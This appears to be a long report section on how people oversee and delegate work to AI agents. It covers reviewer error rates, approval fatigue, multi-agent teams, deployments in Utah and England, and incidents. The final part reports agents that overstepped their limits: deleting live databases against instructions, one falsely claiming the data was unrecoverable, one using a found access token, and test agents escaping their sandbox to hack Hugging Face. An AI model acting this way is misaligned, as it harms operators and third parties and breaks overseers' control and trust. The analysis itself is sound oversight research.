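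Incentives also affect how much people rely on AI. In five experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with access to mostly wrong AI advice almost stopped admitting that they didn't know an answer, and were about two and a half times as confident. Participants rewarded for accuracy asked the AI less often and answered more accurately, but they still seldom said they didn't know. A company could similarly reward reviewers for the errors they find, though paying them for each case they close would probably make their checking worse.

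### How many errors reviewers catch

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 36 people who knew some Python could catch a coding agent's mistakes. Each person used the agent for six short programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't reveal. The instructions had warned that passing the tests didn't guarantee correct code.

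Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 79% of the tasks where they failed to fix it, they rated their confidence in the code 4 or 5 out of 5. A company therefore can't find its weak reviews by asking reviewers how sure they are. Time was a better guide. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes when they caught the defect and 5.8 when they missed it, although some of the extra time presumably went on the repair.

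The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and the six beginners fixed 17%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The overall fix rate rose from 28% in the first half of the session to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their earlier results. Practice could explain some of the increase, but the increase also fits Jones and colleagues' finding that feedback matters.

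Seeing the agent fail may make people more alert only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the agent had visibly failed on the previous task, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it needs a larger test.

Better displays may speed up reviews without making them more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three 12-person studies of an agent that operates a web browser. In the first, people asked it how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and ten of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. The researchers later built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors about 0.65 standard deviations faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed, though 12 people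 are too few to rule out a useful gain. When they missed an error, they were more confident with the new display that the agent was right. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had followed a reasonable process, so a tidy account of its steps can be misleading.

Experts miss many errors as well. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct assessments.

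These results make review look less worthwhile than it did in the earlier cost examples, which assumed that a reviewer catches 80% of errors. If a reviewer catches only 40%, a $10 review of each decision by an agent that errs in 2% of cases pays for itself only when an error costs more than $1,250, instead of $625. False alarms add to the cost. If 20 of 1,000 refund proposals were wrong, reviewers with the EduPanel experts' rates would catch about nine of them and object to 98 good ones.

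### Approval fatigue

People who supervise agents often have to approve individual actions as well as finished work. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, the permission experiment mentioned earlier, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated agent through a day of emails and travel. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what participants had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass.

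Participants who had to approve every action allowed 94% of the necessary actions and 40% of the overreaching ones. Allowing an overreaching action was not always a mistake. Most participants allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that call, participants allowed 32% of the overreaching actions.

Another group could write rules in advance to allow a kind of action, forbid it or have the agent ask. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, then approved 67% of the overreaching actions that the agent asked about. They received about 11 requests each, compared with 18 for people who had to approve each action individually, so fewer interruptions didn't lead to stricter decisions. The session took about 11 minutes, which is too short to show what happens after weeks of requests.

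Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission requests and that people stop paying close attention after many prompts. The acceptance rate alone isn't proof of careless review, because most requests may be harmless. If 2% of an agent's requests were overreaching and its users behaved like the participants who approved every action individually, they would accept 93% of all requests and still stop 60% of the overreaching ones. People who refused 7% of requests at random would have the same acceptance rate but stop only 7% of the overreaching ones. To tell careful users from careless ones, a company could plant known errors and count how many they catch, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes.

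Other evidence suggests that approval fatigue is real but doesn't show how common it is. Only 47.7% of the software practitioners surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* believed they read permission requests carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files. The reports cover only cases where agents mishandled files, so they can't show how often such habits are harmless.

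The best evidence on how attention changes over months comes from real code reviews. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who gave 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests over about seven months. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while the average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human contributors' changes in the same projects declined over the period.

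Yu and colleagues think the drop in comments points to habit more than to justified trust. But the agents received updates during the period, so their code may have improved and needed fewer comments. The study didn't measure code quality directly, so it can't separate the two explanations.

To reduce approval fatigue, Anthropic has another model approve or block Claude Code's riskier actions. In a test, that model let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. The test included only actions that an employee had refused or that somebody had flagged later, so the rate for dangerous actions that nobody noticed could be higher. Anthropic doesn't recommend the feature as a replacement for careful human review when the stakes are high.

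### How delegation can encourage dishonesty

People may also behave differently when an agent acts for them. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reported 13 experiments on this. In the first, 597 people reported ten private die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could profit by lying. The researchers randomly assigned them to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a machine in one of three ways.

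| How people reported their rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| They told the machine what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| They chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The second study had 801 participants, and those offered a machine could decline it. About half delegated, and their honesty was almost the same as in the first study.

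The researchers attribute the result to vague instructions, which let people profit from a lie without having to spell it out. Similarly, a shop manager who would never tell an agent to reject valid claims might give it a target for reducing refunds and not ask how it does so. A company can limit this risk by giving its agents explicit rules, but a quarter of participants cheated even when they had to write the rules themselves.

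The vagueness seems to matter more than whether the agent is a machine. When 390 people wrote ordinary instructions for human and AI agents in the die-roll task, about a quarter of the instructions asked for cheating, with no clear difference between those written for humans and those written for AI. In a similar tax experiment, people intended AI agents to declare 82.9% of their income and human agents 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference.

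The human and AI agents differed much more. Human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. AI models carried out about 95% of such requests in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task. Adding an explicit prohibition to the user's instructions reduced the models' compliance the most. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now old, so these rates may not apply to current models. The experiment showing that people cheat more with a profit dial used no language model, so newer models don't make its result out of date.

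### From the laboratory to the firm

In most of these experiments, the person using the AI also decided how much to rely on it. In a company, a manager may decide that an agent will settle refunds, regardless of what the clerks prefer. The manager may also see only a monthly total, not the agent's individual mistakes. We therefore can't use Zhu and colleagues' finding that players preferred an adviser to predict how quickly firms will delegate.

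The error rates in experiments are also unrealistically high. Four of the six tasks in Dissanayake and colleagues' study contained a defect, and about a quarter of the ratings in the EduPanel test concerned planted errors. A reviewer who sees one error in 500 cases may become less alert and catch a smaller share. But a company can train its reviewers for months and have software block large payments, so a single reviewer's misses don't measure a whole firm's losses.

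Most studies of AI delegation measure intentions or self-reported use, according to *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026), so they don't observe consequential decisions. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked people about hypothetical agents and acknowledges that their preferences might change after they experience real errors and benefits.

Long jobs are another gap in the evidence. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that nearly all its evidence on human oversight predates agents that work for long periods. Short laboratory tasks may still resemble many existing products. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. But short tasks are a much poorer guide to an agent that works for a day and then gives its reviewer hundreds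 of linked decisions to check.

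## Agent teams in narrow professional fields

When people can't keep up with checking an agent's decisions, other agents can do part of the checking. In a multi-agent system, several agents divide a job, pass work to one another or check one another. Such systems are still uncommon. Deloitte found that even among organisations already piloting agents, only 15% had scaled agents that work together across functions. Multi-agent systems could speed up delegation considerably if they became reliable within a narrow field, such as renewing prescriptions or settling small insurance claims, even if they were useless at everything else.

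### How a team divides and checks its work

The agents in a team are often copies of the same language model, each with its own instructions, tools and share of the information. An insurer might have one agent read the policy, another assess photographs of the damage and a third look for signs of fraud. The agents send each other written messages, and ordinary software controls which agents receive them.

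*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared four designs for agent teams. In an independent team, the agents never communicate, and the system simply joins their answers. In a centralised team, a coordinating agent hands out parts of the task, checks the results and combines them. The members of a decentralised team debate their findings until they reach a consensus. A hybrid team has a coordinator, but its members can also message each other directly.

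Dividing the work lets agents search in parallel and gives each of them less to keep track of. But an agent's message usually leaves out some of the information the agent had. If the damage agent reports "burst pipe, $900" without mentioning that the photograph shows years of rust, the policy agent has no reason to apply the policy's exclusion for gradual damage. Teams also have problems familiar from computer networks, according to *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026). For example, two agents may make conflicting changes to the same record, or the whole team may have to wait for its slowest member.

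*EAIR* (2026) tested a team of business agents on a contract with three defects. The most important was a clause on where data would be stored, which broke a company policy that only the legal agent could look up. Some failures occurred when the team chose an agent to review the contract, and others when it passed the review's evidence on for approval. Agents bid for the work by rating their own ability, and based on the results, the paper favours assigning work by independently tested expertise.

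### When a team beats one agent

Kim and colleagues tested 260 combinations of model, design and type of task. Single agents and teams had the same tools and total reasoning budget, so a team couldn't do better just by using more computing power. The table shows average success rates.

| Type of task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% (centralised) | About 55% (independent) |
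| Finding information on the web | 32% | 35% (decentralised) | About 21% (independent) |
| Common office tasks | 63% | 66% (decentralised) | About 56% (independent) |
| Command-line computer tasks | 34% | 35% (independent) | 28% (centralised) |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% (hybrid) | 44% (independent) |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 35% (hybrid) | 17% (independent) |

The financial tasks divide naturally. One agent can read a company's filings while another follows regulatory news and a third assesses the company's operations, and the coordinator then combines their findings. The Minecraft tasks are sequences of steps that each depend on earlier ones, such as looking up a recipe, moving the materials and making the object. A team that split these steps among different agents used much of its budget on messages about a job that one agent could finish in three turns.

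Teams also helped less when a single agent was already good at the task. Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents starts to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. The general pattern is the best-supported result in their statistical analysis, but the exact threshold is uncertain because it depends on a coefficient that isn't significantly different from zero. Office tasks are an exception in the table. A single agent succeeded at them 63% of the time, yet a decentralised team did slightly better. If the pattern holds, better models will make teams less useful for today's tasks, though companies may then give teams harder ones.

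Coordination takes a lot of work. A single agent needed 7.2 turns per task on average, a centralised team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. On the curve Kim and colleagues fitted, going from three agents to six would nearly triple the turns. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent when they had about eight members. This finding concerns token use, not quality, and total token use still rose as teams grew.

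Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2-fold and centralised teams 4.4-fold. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, not how many more tasks the teams got wrong. Averaged over all the tests, single agents failed at 53% of tasks, centralised teams at 54% and independent teams at 63%. A coordinator who checks the work therefore seems to help, but not enough to make centralised teams better than single agents on average.

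A coordinator can also be a weak point. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an experiment with 29,000 runs in which researchers introduced faults into the messages between agents. Flat teams still completed 53% of their tasks because the evidence could reach its destination by another route, while teams organized as a sequence or hierarchy completed only about 3%. In 21% of failures, there was no immediate sign of a problem.

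### Later tests of single agents and teams

Two later studies suggest that many reported gains from teams come from extra computation. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and teams equal numbers of reasoning tokens to answer questions that require combining several facts. At every budget except the smallest, a single agent did best or was statistically tied with the best team.

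Their explanation comes from information theory. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything available to a single agent and *M* the messages that a team produces from *C*. The data processing inequality states that

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*),

where *I* is how much one quantity reveals about another. A summary can lose information about the answer but can't add any, so an agent that made perfect use of *C* would do at least as well as the team. Real models often overlook details in long documents, and Tran and Kiela predict that teams become competitive when this problem is severe. The inequality also applies to a fixed body of information. An agent looking for facts across many company filings has to decide where to search, which may be one reason teams did so well at financial analysis.

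*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team made up of a planner, an executor and a critic, all using the same small model. The team completed 76.9% of simulated household tasks and the single agent 75.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The team called the model 1.8 times as often, and the planner and critic didn't change the executor's decisions. A stronger model might make a more useful critic.

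*Dynamic Coordination Strategy Selection for Enterprise Multi-Agent Systems* (Tuan, 2026) used tasks closer to professional work, giving single agents and three kinds of team 30 business tasks from six industries. On rule-based compliance checks, a single agent scored highest with all four models tested. Tuan examined 62 cases where a team had scored clearly lower, and all 62 contained incorrect citations of regulations or sanctions lists. A check against a fixed threshold has one right answer, so additional opinions mostly added chances for mistakes. A separate AI system scored the answers, and when Tuan tried a different one, a team scored higher than the single agent with one of the four models.

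Most of these experiments used small models or models from 2025, so their success rates are out of date. The contrast between tasks that divide naturally and tasks that don't is more likely to last, because it depends on the work as well as the model. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026) also found large differences in how coordination grew with team size between runs with the same model and task, so one successful trial isn't enough for a company to choose a design.

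### Results on professional assignments

Recent tests with longer assignments show that AI systems are far from doing a whole professional job without review. According to OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence*, a version of GPT-6.2 Astra configured for lawyers earned full credit on 20.8% of 120 legal assignments, such as reviewing commercial leases and outlining questions for witnesses. This was the highest score on the test, compared with 15.0% for the ordinary version of the model.

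A model can do a lot of useful work and still rarely earn full credit, because the work must meet every requirement and contain no material claim that the source documents don't support. If an assignment had 20 requirements and a model met each one 92.5% of the time, independently of the others, it would earn full credit on only 21% of assignments.

Astra for Law averaged 0.03 misleading unsupported claims per assignment, or about four in the whole test. These can explain only a few of its 95 failures, so most must have had other causes, such as leaving out something the brief required. A lawyer can look up a citation, but she will notice a missing clause only if she knows it should be there. On a separate test of legal research, 53.8% of answers passed every check. Less than two months earlier, about 46% had.

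In finance, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of questions about real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts. A model with a 91% chance of being right on each attempt at any question would score about the same, and so would a model that was always right on 62.5% of the questions and always wrong on the rest. The second model would be much easier to delegate to if a company could tell in advance which questions it would get right.

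These results come from OpenAI, which sells the models and chooses which tests to publicise. Models did worse in a test by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that the best model completed 12% of the assignments across 11 fields, and that nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. One finance assignment required finding the relevant facts among about 2,000 files on a mock private-equity deal.

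By contrast, GDPval, a 2025 OpenAI test, provided all the necessary information with each task, and Claude Opus 4.1 came close to matching human professionals, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*. The tests differ in other ways too, but finding the right information seems to be a large part of what still makes professional work hard for AI. This favours narrow fields with standard documents. A small insurance claim usually comes with a form, a policy and a few photographs, whereas a company acquisition may involve thousands of files.

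### Uneven competence within one profession

Agents can also be reliable at one part of a job and poor at another. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, estimates how often agents complete tasks for the company's AI researchers without help. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs (watching for problems while a new model learns from data), 35% at launching such runs, and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

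The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) also reports that, in the same research, agents succeeded at 72% of technical questions but only 29% of attempts to build environments for training and testing models. Because success varies this much between tasks even within a single company, a manager would do better to delegate authority for one kind of task at a time than to rely on a general claim that AI can do research.

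Even a 79% success rate is too low for many unsupervised jobs. Under the earlier review rule, a $10 review that catches 40% of errors would pay for itself if a failure cost more than about $120. A missed fault in a large training run could waste far more. Some failures are also hard to spot. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

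Between March and October, the agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over. If they learned to avoid tasks that agents usually fail, the success rate would rise even if the agents had not improved. If they gave better agents harder work, the figures would understate the improvement.

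### Prescription renewals in Utah

Some authorities have already allowed AI systems to work in narrow professional fields. In January 2026, Utah announced a trial in which an AI system from Doctronic helps decide whether to renew prescriptions. It was the first state-approved programme of its kind in the US, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026).

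*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) explains that the trial covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure and diabetes. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* bars the AI from issuing new prescriptions, handling controlled or addictive substances, or changing a patient's treatment.

Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes how an AI system renews prescriptions. The system verifies the patient's identity, checks that they are in Utah, and asks about symptoms, side effects and other medicines. It passes any problems to a human clinician. If it finds none, it can send the renewal straight to the pharmacy for $4. But during the first phase, a physician has to review the first 250 renewals in each drug class.

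Physicians were still approving the AI's work when Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported on the trial results published in May. The AI had recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The physicians work for Doctronic and the sample was small, so the independent review that Utah has started should be more informative.

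A disagreement doesn't necessarily mean the AI was wrong, because two doctors might also disagree. But at a rate of 9%, physicians would dispute more than 20 renewals in 250, so Utah needs to decide which disagreements count as errors before it ends routine review. Even 250 renewals without an error would only show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate for that class of drug was below about 1.2%.

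The system may also lack important information. In a memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) examined whether the trial should require access to a patient's existing health records. Without them, the AI may depend on patients to mention a relevant diagnosis or a drug that somebody else prescribed. Adding agents wouldn't solve this problem if they all worked from the same questionnaire.

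### Small debt claims in England

In spring 2025, the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield AI to provide legal services in England and Wales, describing it as the first purely AI-based law firm it had authorised. Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. The founder told Legal Futures that approval took eight months (*SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*).

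Clients of Garfield, an AI law firm, upload invoices and contracts, and the AI prepares documents, handles correspondence and guides them through the claim. By mid-2026, clients had started more than 600 claims, according to Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI powered law firm*. In June, a freelancer who used Garfield won £7,000 in unpaid fees, which the firm called its first court victory, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *First litigation win for AI law firm* (2026). The AI prepared the documents, but The Lawyer Portal (2026) reports that a human barrister represented the freelancer in court.

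Garfield does not do some of the riskiest work. The Legal AI Index's *Garfield.Law* states that the AI doesn't propose case law, because the risk of it inventing a case is high, and that named solicitors remain accountable. Utah's ban on the use of AI for controlled drugs and treatment changes has a similar purpose. Both authorities made an AI system easier to approve by excluding tasks where an error would be especially likely or harmful.

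*Future of law* (Thomas, 2026) reports that the SRA has since authorised another AI-based firm, approving LawFairy, which deals with immigration, in February 2026. It adds that no other country currently takes the same approach. These approvals show that a regulator will license AI systems for a defined field, but the number of claims started doesn't show how well Garfield handles them. We would need to know how many claims succeeded and how often a solicitor had to correct the AI.

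### What reliable teams would change

To see how bounded competence could speed up delegation, suppose an insurer handles 1,000 small claims a day, each with five steps: registering the claim, checking the policy, assessing the damage, looking for fraud and calculating the payment. At first, a separate AI tool does each step, and a person spends four minutes reviewing the result before the next step begins. The reviews take 1,000 × 5 × 4 minutes, or about 333 hours a day.

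Now suppose a team of agents becomes reliable enough to do all five steps without a person in between. A person reviews each finished claim for six minutes and spends another 30 minutes on each exception, a claim the team can't settle within its limits. If 10% of claims are exceptions, the final reviews take 100 hours and the exceptions take 50. The table also shows what happens if the team passes half of its claims to a person, or if people stop reviewing most of the ordinary ones.

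| Arrangement | Human time per day |
|---|---|
| A person reviews all five steps | 333 hours |
| One final review of every claim, with 10% exceptions | 150 hours |
| One final review of every claim, with 50% exceptions | 350 hours |
| Final reviews for only 5% of ordinary claims, with 10% exceptions | About 55 hours |

Removing the handovers between steps cuts the time from 333 hours to 150, as in Demirer and colleagues' theory of task chains. A person still approves every payment, so the agents need no new authority to make decisions. Cutting the time further, to 55 hours, requires the insurer to let agents settle most claims themselves.

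The new arrangement saves time only if fewer than about 47% of claims are exceptions. If a team cut exceptions from 80% to 50%, the insurer would still have no reason to adopt it. At 40%, the team would save 33 hours a day. Adoption could therefore come in a jump, as in the task-chain theory, especially if many insurers have similar costs.

Agents with narrow competence would also be easier to approve. Utah could approve a list of drugs without deciding whether AI should practise medicine in general. An insurer could limit its agents to water damage claims below $1,000, test them on similar past claims and estimate the largest loss from a single mistake. Anyone insuring against the agents' errors would need much the same information to set a price. If the team did well, the company could add another type of claim and test that separately.

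Existing evidence gives some support to this scenario. *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* (Richardson, Meyers and colleagues, 2026) tested systems that decide whether to offer insurance to small businesses. On artificial but realistic applications, a multi-agent system did better than two simpler ones. Its advantage was largest when a decision required several steps or information was missing, because it made fewer approvals that the evidence didn't support.

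But *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (2026) describes the applications of such teams in insurance as relatively limited. *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026) lists the economic case and when to call in a person as subjects that still need research.

### Finding the right exceptions

A low exception rate is good only if the team passes on the right cases. *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026) analyses a similar arrangement, in which a cheap check decides what needs a more expensive review. If *π* is the share of work that contains a problem, *r* the share of problems that the check detects and *f* the share of sound work that it wrongly passes on, the share sent for further review is

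*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*.

Suppose 50 of the insurer's 1,000 claims contain a problem. The agents flag 40 of them, along with 60 claims that are fine, so the exception rate is 10%. The other ten problem claims look ordinary. If the final reviewer catches 40% of errors, roughly the rate in the coding and teaching experiments, she will find four and miss six. Without a final review, all ten would go through.

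Another team might escalate no claims. This would cut the insurer's work to 100 hours a day and make the team look more efficient, but all 50 problem claims would reach the final reviewer as ordinary ones. The insurer therefore has to keep checking a sample of the claims that the agents classified as routine.

*Constrained Process Maps for Multi-Agent Generative AI Workflows* (Joshi and Rudow, 2026) illustrates the danger with an experiment in which AI agents judged whether 112 chatbot replies about self-harm were safe. In the teams, one agent assessed each reply first, and uncertain cases could go to agents specialising in risk or law and finally to a person. A single agent working alone sent an average of 17.2 replies to a person, while different versions of the team sent between 0.2 and 4.2. Accuracy was 70% for the single agent and between 84% and 88% for the teams.

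Much of that improvement came from the team deciding cases that the single agent had passed to a person, since those cases counted against the single agent's accuracy. The most dangerous mistake, labelling an unsafe reply as safe, happened 0.2 times per run with the single agent and 0.6 to 1.0 times with the teams. That difference could be due to chance, but the experiment gives no evidence that less human review made the process safer.

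### Shared mistakes and rare cases

Agents that check one another may make the same mistakes. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that agents with the same training data, instructions, tools or sources will make correlated errors. If one checking agent misses 20% of errors, adding a second that is equally accurate and entirely independent would cut the share missed to 4%. But if half of the first agent's misses come from a gap in knowledge that all the agents share, 10% of all errors will get past any number of them.

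Using different models should reduce this problem, but some of them may be weaker. In a small test of web searches, Kim and colleagues found that centralised teams of mixed models scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams that used only the strong model. Mixed decentralised teams scored 2 points higher. A company could also make checks more independent by giving the checking agent different evidence, such as a repair company's invoice instead of the first agent's summary.

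Rare cases are harder to handle because testing may miss them. If a company processes 1,000 claims a day for 250 working days a year, a problem that affects one claim in 10,000 will occur about 25 times a year. Yet a test of 1,500 claims has an 86% chance of containing no such case. Narrow limits help with rare claims that are obviously unusual, such as very large ones. They don't help with claims that look ordinary and differ only in one missing detail.

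People also make mistakes on unusual claims, but copies of one agent might all misread a new type of claim in the same way, which 40 employees probably wouldn't do. An insurer could limit the damage by introducing the agent team in one region first or by capping how much it can pay out in a day. Either measure would slow the spread of authority to agents but give the insurer time to notice a repeated mistake.

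### Signatures and human skill

A rule that a qualified person must approve every case would limit the savings even if the team were excellent. In the claims example, the insurer could still reduce its human work from 333 hours a day to 150, but it couldn't get down to 55 by ending the final reviews. It might be tempted to cut each review from six minutes to one instead, which would save another 83 hours a day and comply with the rule on paper, but would leave the agents with most of the real authority.

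The reviewers' work would also become harder. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that a percentage alone doesn't define a workable policy, so a company needs to know how many cases its staff will receive. For the insurer, a 10% exception rate means 100 difficult claims and 50 hours of work every day, enough to occupy six or seven people full-time. If a storm doubled the number of claims and raised the exception rate to 30%, those people would face 300 hours of work a day.

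Their successors might also lack the necessary experience. People usually learn to recognise an odd claim by handling many normal ones, and here the agents handle nearly all of those. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that naming a person to receive exceptions doesn't preserve that person's skill. The company may not notice the loss for years, since its experienced employees would keep handling exceptions well until they left.

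To keep people in practice, the insurer could have them settle 20 randomly chosen claims a day from scratch, before they see the agents' decisions. At 30 minutes each, this would take ten hours a day, a small part of the time saved. The insurer could also count these claims towards the sample it uses to check its agents.

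## Failures and how organisations responded

When an agent causes serious damage, we might expect its owner to take back some of its authority. Six cases from 2025 and 2026 show what companies did. In three of them a coding agent reportedly damaged a live system, in two a company relied too heavily on AI for customer service, and in the sixth, agents being tested broke into another company's computers.

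### Coding agents and live data

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's coding agent, which builds and runs software for users. His instructions gave the agent little authority. He had declared a freeze on changes and, as SFist (2025) reports, told it to show him every proposed change first. But the agent had write access to his live database, and it deleted the contents.

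The agent then reported that the data couldn't be restored, but Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered it himself. Replit's chief executive offered him a refund, and the company began automatically separating test databases from live ones. It also improved its recovery tools and developed a mode in which the agent can only plan. None of these changes requires a person to approve every action.

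On 24 April 2026, a coding agent erased the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the deletion took nine seconds and a single request to the cloud provider. The agent, Cursor running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task when its login details failed. According to The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’*, it found an access token stored elsewhere and used it to run a deletion command. The token had no restrictions, and the command required no confirmation.

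After an AI agent deleted PocketOS's production database, some rental firms couldn't find the records of customers who had come to pick up their cars. Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company* reports that three months of reservations disappeared and that PocketOS recovered its data two days later, while The Indian Express describes only a partial backup with significant gaps. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, called for stricter controls and better backups, and said that instructions to a model are "advisory, not enforcing". It's unclear how PocketOS changed its own use of agents.

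The third case is disputed. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times (FT) report about Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. The FT reported that in December 2025 engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes without oversight, and Kiro decided to delete and rebuild a system, causing a 13-hour outage. Kiro reportedly had the same permissions as a human operator, and no second person had to approve its changes.

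Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the event had affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions, that no customer had contacted it about the interruption, and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because a badly configured role can explain why Kiro was able to delete the system but not what led it to do so.

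After the outage, Amazon added human approval by making peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that managers had also set a goal of 80% weekly use of the tool and were tracking adoption closely.

Much of the press coverage of the two deletions quoted the agents' apologies. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked", and the agent at PocketOS wrote that it had guessed instead of checking. These statements are poor evidence of what went wrong, because a language model asked to explain its actions will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is correct. Logs and permission settings are more useful for finding the cause.

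### Customer service at two companies

Commonwealth Bank of Australia had used an AI voice bot to answer calls to its general enquiries line. In July 2025 the bank announced 90 job cuts, 45 of them because of the bot, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bank had expected its staff to get about 2,000 fewer calls a week, but The Market Online reports that calls increased. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* describes managers offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones.

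The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank admitted that the 45 roles weren't redundant, apologised, and reversed the job cuts, letting the affected staff choose between staying and voluntary redundancy. It also began a review of its internal processes, but it didn't announce that it was withdrawing the bot.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is often cited as having gone back to human staff. In 2024 it said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents, Fortune (2024) reports. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had given too much weight to cost and the result was "lower quality". Klarna hasn't quantified the loss.

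Klarna's return to human staff began with just two freelance agents, according to Fortune (2025), and a spokesperson said the company was still "AI-first". PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* adds that Siemiatkowski hoped freelancers would eventually replace a few thousand outsourced human agents, so the plan was largely to replace existing human agents, not the AI. Klarna also promised that customers could always reach a person. By early 2026 the AI assistant was doing the work of more than 850 agents, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*, about a fifth more than in 2024. Klarna may also have gained customers, so the AI's share of the work could have grown less than that, or not at all.

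### Agents that escaped a test

The best-documented case of 2026 began in July, when OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents were supposed to work in isolated virtual computers but got around the controls and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. They obtained some private data and took control of some of the company's servers. They also entered parts of OpenAI's research systems.

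An independent investigation found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up without permission. Unlike in the other cases, nobody had delegated this activity, and the agents had real control over systems where they had no formal authority.

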